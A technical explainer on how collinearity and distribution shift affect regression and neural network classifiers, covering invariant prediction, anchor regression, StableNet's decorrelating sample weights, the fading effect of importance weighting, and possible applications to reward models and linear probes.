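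The design with the least bias has the same averages of the inputs' powers and products as the region, up to an order that depends on the omitted terms. Because Δ = Σ⁻¹c, a design with the same means, Σ and c as the region gives the OLS coefficients that are the best linear ones for that region.

Spreading observations across the input range can reduce the bias caused by a term missing from the model. For example, a straight-line model with one input, x, between −1 and 1 might omit a term in x². If half the observations are at each end, x² always equals 1 in the data, so the model adds the full effect of the missing term to every prediction. If the observations are spread evenly instead, the squared bias averaged over the range is only a sixth as large. With several inputs, the same principle favours data in which they vary separately over the whole region where the model will be used.

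### Using several environments

Analysts who already have data from several environments can pool them. In the last row of the table above, pooling equal numbers of houses from two towns gives a slope error of 0.09. Fitting each town separately and averaging the coefficients would give 0.44, because the inaccurate coefficients from the correlated town would count as much as the accurate ones from the other. *Pooling Versus Ensembling for Ridge Regression Under Covariate Shift* (Ramchandran and Mukherjee, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about noise. One well-tuned ridge regression on pooled data always beats a combination of separately tuned ones if the groups differ only in their inputs, the linear model is correct and the coefficients are random.

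Environment labels can also show which associations change. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, assume that some set of inputs predicts the outcome with the same coefficients and the same error distribution in every environment. Their method tests every set of inputs for this property and returns only the inputs that appear in all the sets that pass. With high probability, every input it returns belongs to the assumed set. If two towns have different building codes for power sockets, a model that uses sockets in place of rooms needs different coefficients in each town, so it fails the test.

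The method can only use changes that occurred in training. If both towns have the same building code, sockets may pass as a substitute for rooms, and the method then returns neither. If all environments are identical, it identifies no variables. The mechanism that produces the outcome must also stay the same across environments.

Misspecification causes a different problem. Buyers value houses identically in both towns, but a misspecified OLS model gives area and rooms different coefficients in the correlated and uncorrelated towns. With enough data, a linear version of the test would therefore reject area and rooms. Kuang and colleagues object that methods of this kind ignore how misspecification and distribution shift interact. Peters and colleagues do examine some forms of misspecification and outline an extension to nonlinear models.

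Anchor regression is less strict. An anchor is a variable that nothing else in the system influences, such as the town or year of data collection. The method splits each prediction error into the part that the anchors predict linearly and the remainder, then minimizes the sum of their squares, with the squared anchor part multiplied by κ. When κ = 1, this is OLS. Larger values of κ push the average error in each environment closer to zero.

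Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in a linear causal model, this criterion equals the worst mean squared error over a set of shifts. The shifts must move the variables in directions in which the anchors moved them in training, and κ limits their size. In their example a hidden variable affects both X and Y, and the causal coefficient of X is 1. The anchor takes the values −1 and +1 and shifts X by that amount. Their equations give these mean squared errors when X shifts by a new amount:

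| Shift in X | OLS (coefficient 1.67) | Anchor regression, κ = 5 (1.29) | Causal coefficient (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 1.8 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 14.3 | 6.1 | 5.0 |

The causal coefficient is the safest for very large shifts, but it gives up accuracy for small and moderate ones.

When the anchors are environment labels, anchor regression learns from differences in averages between environments, so it doesn't respond to shifts that change only correlations. If the two towns have the same average area and the same average number of rooms, the pooled model's average error is zero in both. Anchor regression then gives the same coefficients as OLS on the pooled data, whatever the value of κ.

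Reweighting needs only one environment, but it relies on the assumption that the data contain every stable variable, and an analyst with one environment can't check this by testing whether the relation holds in another. Kuang and colleagues argue, however, that methods based on several environments don't perform well under shifts that never occurred in training.

Adding environments does not help an invariance method if the relation between inputs and output differs across them. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, therefore train a separate classifier for each environment and combine the classifiers from the environments most similar to the new one. Their method requires a batch of inputs from the new environment, as does Zuo and Wang's adaptive selection.

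Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning Under Mixed Shifts*, combine environment labels with sample weights. They give more weight to samples that the model predicts badly, rather than trying to decorrelate the inputs. In their hardest simulation, a spurious input matched the label in 99.9% and 90% of samples in the two training environments, but in only 20% and 0.1% in the test environments. Worst-group accuracy was 60.5% when the weights applied only to the prediction loss, and 68.4% when the same weights also applied to the penalty for differences between environments.

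## Decorrelating the features of neural networks

An image classifier computes its own input variables, unlike a model that takes floor area and number of rooms from a table. Its layers turn pixels into several hundred numbers called features, which may respond to fur or water, for example. The last layer is a linear model that combines the features into a score for each class. If most dogs in the training photographs are near water, the features for dogs and for water are collinear, and the last layer may use the water features to recognise dogs.

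*Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2021) extended DWR's approach to the features learned by neural networks. Its method, StableNet, weights the training images to make these features less dependent on each other.

### What carries over from linear models

If an analyst freezes the earlier layers and fits only the last one by least squares, the features are ordinary inputs to a linear regression. The formula Δ = Σ⁻¹c then applies, as does the theorem by Xu and colleagues that independence weights give unstable variables a coefficient of zero.

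Usually, though, training changes the features too, and a network can have uncorrelated features and still make unstable predictions. In the house example with a correlation of 0.99, an earlier layer might compute the sum and difference of area and rooms, each rescaled to variance 1. If the inputs are normally distributed, these two features are independent, so a decorrelation method would leave all the weights equal. But any linear function of area and rooms is also a linear function of their sum and difference, so least squares makes the same predictions as before. The error in the uncorrelated town is still $72,000, because the difference feature has 100 times its training variance there.

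A network can also have a single feature that responds to both dogs and water. The last layer then can't give dogs and water separate coefficients, whatever the weights. This weakens the interpretation in *A Survey of Out-of-distribution Generalization for Graph Machine Learning* (2024) that each decorrelated feature's remaining correlation with the label reflects a direct causal effect. Yu and colleagues describe StableNet more cautiously, as an empirical extension of the linear methods.

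### How StableNet works

StableNet starts by weighting all training examples equally. It then alternates between training the network on the weighted classification loss and adjusting the example weights to reduce the dependence between features. The finished network doesn't need the example weights to make predictions.

To measure the dependence between two features, StableNet applies random functions of the form

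√2 cos(ωz + φ)

to each. Here z is the feature's value, ω is a random draw from the standard normal distribution, and φ is a random angle between 0 and 2π. These functions are known as random Fourier features. If two features are independent, every function of one is uncorrelated with every function of the other. With five functions of each feature, there are 25 covariances per pair, and StableNet adds up their squares. It then looks for non-negative weights with an average of 1 that minimise the total over all pairs.

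S and the cubic term h are dependent but uncorrelated, so DWR's linear covariances miss the dependence, while random cosines can detect it. On NICO, a set of photographs of objects in varied contexts, StableNet was more accurate with the cosines than with linear covariances alone. StableNet compares only two features at a time, so it can miss a dependence among three.

Zhang and colleagues' printed formula for the weighted covariance multiplies each of the two functions by the sample's weight, so the weight is squared in their product. The covariance of the weighted data should include the weight only once. Suppose two inputs, each equal to −1 or +1, have a correlation of 0.99. If all samples whose two inputs match get one weight and all others get another, the weights that make the printed formula equal zero reduce the correlation only to 0.87. The formula may be a misprint.

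The weights should decorrelate the features over the whole training set, but the network trains on small batches of images. StableNet therefore stores several groups of features and weights, each the size of a batch. It measures dependence between features over the current batch and the stored groups, but adjusts only the current batch's weights. It then replaces each stored group with α times its old values plus 1 − α times the current batch's values. The groups have different values of α, so some change slowly and others quickly. On NICO, storing more groups raised accuracy slightly and made the results much less variable.

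### Results on images

Zhang and colleagues compared StableNet with ordinary training of the same network, ResNet-18. Two of their datasets have four domains each. PACS contains photos, art, cartoons and sketches, and VLCS combines four photograph collections. They trained on three domains and tested on the fourth. In the unbalanced versions, one training domain supplied five times as many images as each of the others. For NICO, the contexts also differed between classes. The table shows test accuracy:

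| Test | Ordinary training | StableNet | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, balanced | 79.9% | 84.7% | 85.2% |
| PACS, unbalanced | 72.9% | 79.7% | 76.1% |
| VLCS, balanced | 72.5% | 77.7% | 76.2% |
| VLCS, unbalanced | 61.5% | 68.0% | 64.5% |
| NICO, unbalanced | 51.7% | 59.8% | 57.6% |

They also varied the strength of a spurious correlation, using handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds. In training, each digit appeared mostly on crops of one background image. In the test data, those crops became the main background of a different digit. With random backgrounds, StableNet was only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary network. Its advantage was 1.6 points when 50% of a digit's training images had the main background, 3.1 points at 70% and 9.4 points at 95%.

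StableNet thus helped most when the spurious correlation was strongest, as one would expect if its weights weaken that correlation. But the experiment varied the correlation between backgrounds and labels, not the collinearity of the learned features, so it can't show whether a small modelling error grew like 1/γ.

Later comparisons found smaller gains. In *NICO++* (2022), which used the larger ResNet-50, StableNet raised average accuracy from 77.6% to 78.8% on one set of test contexts and from 79.1% to 80.2% on another. Networks trained on images from the test contexts reached 85.5% and 86.3%, so StableNet closed about 15% of the gap. This comparison isn't fully independent either, since three of StableNet's authors had created the original NICO dataset.

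*Improving Generalization via Meta-Learning on Hard Samples* (2024) reports that StableNet barely improved on ordinary training on two datasets where the test images come from new sources. It scored 70.3% against 70.2% on medical images, and 71.5% against 71.3% on wildlife photographs. The paper calls StableNet the closest competitor to its own method, but four other reweighting methods did better on the medical images. One of them, MAPLE, was also slightly ahead on the wildlife photographs. MAPLE, from *Model Agnostic Sample Reweighting for Out-of-Distribution Learning* (2023), trains the network in an inner loop and optimises the sample weights in an outer one, without trying to decorrelate features.

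Gains over ordinary training also depend on how well researchers tune the ordinary network. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), which predates StableNet, compared nine methods under identical conditions and found that ordinary training performed as well as the state of the art. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy over seven datasets, compared with 66.0% for invariant risk minimisation.

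### Why sample weights can lose their effect

Sample weights matter when a model can't fit every training sample, because they determine which errors count most. A large network can often fit them all. In regression, every squared error is then zero, so their weighted average is zero whatever the weights.

In classification, the usual loss is about e⁻ᵐ for a sample whose score is on the correct side of the boundary by a large margin m. Giving the sample a weight of 256 has the same effect on its loss as reducing the margin by ln 256, or about 5.5. Once the network classifies every sample correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all its scores, because the loss never reaches zero. The margins grow while the 5.5 stays the same, so the weight matters less and less.

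Suppose the closest samples of two classes lie at −1 and +1 on a line, and the score has slope s. Giving one class a weight of 256 moves the best boundary away from that class by ln 256/(2s), which is 0.28 when s is 10 and 0.003 when s is 1,000.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this with photographs of cats and dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear effect. On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed on a test image's label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting values. The 82% figure uses majority votes over nine networks, which removes some random variation. Flipping 5% of the training labels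 made little difference, since the network could fit the wrong labels too.

The same thing happened when Byrd and Lipton trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. With the more extreme weights, however, the effect took over 100 passes through the data to settle, whereas people usually train BERT for three or four.

Later work supports the result. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) shows how importance weights affect the speed of convergence in linear models when a boundary can separate the classes perfectly. When no boundary can, the weights also affect the intercept of the solution. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) again found that the effect of weighting faded during training on images.

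Byrd and Lipton weighted whole classes, whereas StableNet gives each image its own weight and keeps changing it. Their experiments give reason to doubt that StableNet's gains would last through very long training, but because of this difference they don't show that its weights have no effect.

### When weights still matter

Stopping early preserves the effect, but the analyst has to decide when to stop. Penalising the squared coefficients, as ridge regression does, is another option, and it prevents the scores from growing without limit. Byrd and Lipton found that this penalty restored some of the weights' influence. They found that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not restore it. Dropout also doesn't limit how large the scores grow. On separable data, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* found little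 difference with either method after 10,000 passes. The strength of the penalty may explain the disagreement, since a weak one allows large scores.

Weights also kept some effect in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network using each batch's mean and variance. Byrd and Lipton could not explain why. ResNet-18 normally includes batch normalisation, so batch normalisation may be one reason StableNet's weights had an effect.

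Leaving training samples out changed the predictions even when reweighting them did not, because a sample with a small weight still has to be on the correct side of the boundary and an omitted one does not.

Another option is to retrain only the last layer. Deep Feature Reweighting, from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), first trains a network on all the data as usual. It then freezes the features and fits a new last layer on a smaller dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group (for example, dogs in water, dogs on land, cats in water and cats on land). The method relies on the finding that ordinary training produces features for both the object and the background.

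Retraining the last layer reduces the problem to a linear model with fixed inputs. Like the houses from the uncorrelated town, the balanced dataset supplies combinations that were rare in the original data. But someone has to label the background of each of its images, which StableNet doesn't require.

### Newer uses of decorrelation

Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, decorrelate one feature at a time, mainly to identify which inputs affect the outcome. In one simulation, the outcome is X₁ + X₂ plus noise, and three other inputs are irrelevant. X₁ and X₂ have a correlation of 0.5, and every other pair of inputs has a correlation of 0.8. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, rated the irrelevant inputs as more important than X₁ and X₂. Each irrelevant input has a covariance of 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 with the outcome,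 while X₁ and X₂ each have 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. When the correlation between X₁ and X₂ was also 0.8, their covariance with the outcome was 1.8, and the forest ranked them first.

For neural networks, Fröhlich and colleagues pick one feature for each batch, favouring those that currently matter most to the predictions. They then weight the batch to make that feature independent of the others, much as permutation weighting does for a treatment. The user sets a minimum effective sample size. In their forest experiments, a high minimum gave better predictions and a low one gave better importance scores. In their simulations, importance scores improved for both forests and networks. They also report that the forests often predicted better under distribution shift, but they do not claim this for networks in their list of contributions.

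*Factor Decorrelation Enhanced Data Removal from Deep Predictive Models* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses StableNet's weights in a method for removing a training sample's influence without retraining the network. The method adds H⁻¹ times the sample's gradient to the last layer's coefficients, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Collinear features can make H nearly singular, which can make the update very large, for the same reason that Σ⁻¹c can become large. Decorrelation might therefore make removal more reliable.

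Yang and colleagues report better results than earlier removal methods on five datasets of images, film reviews and social surveys, including under distribution shift. However, in their test on handwritten digits, the original data are 3s and 8s and the shifted data are all other digits. This changes the classes as well as the correlations among features, so it doesn't isolate the effect of collinearity. They also print the same covariance formula with squared weights.

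Other researchers have adapted the approach to graph neural networks. *A Survey of Out-of-distribution Generalization for Graph Machine Learning* describes OOD-GNN, which uses random Fourier features to handle shifts in the size and structure of graphs, and StableGNN, which also learns sample weights.

### Collinearity in language models

The BERT experiment shows that class weights can lose their effect in a language model, but it doesn't vary the correlation between features. Researchers would have to vary that correlation to apply the collinearity account to language models.

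A reward model, which scores a language model's answers, may learn to reward length if the better answers in its training data also tend to be longer. Collinearity is one possible cause, but the people who rated the answers may also have preferred long ones. To separate these explanations, a researcher could keep the rating rule fixed, train reward models on data with different correlations between length and quality, and test them on answers where the two vary independently. If the raters prefer long answers, the models should still reward length even when it is uncorrelated with quality in training.

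Linear probes are simple models trained to detect a concept from a language model's internal features. The linear theory applies more directly to them because those features stay fixed while the probe is trained. If the true statements in the training data are mostly about one topic, a probe for truth may partly detect the topic. Varying the share of true statements on each topic would show how much this error depends on the correlation between truth and topic.
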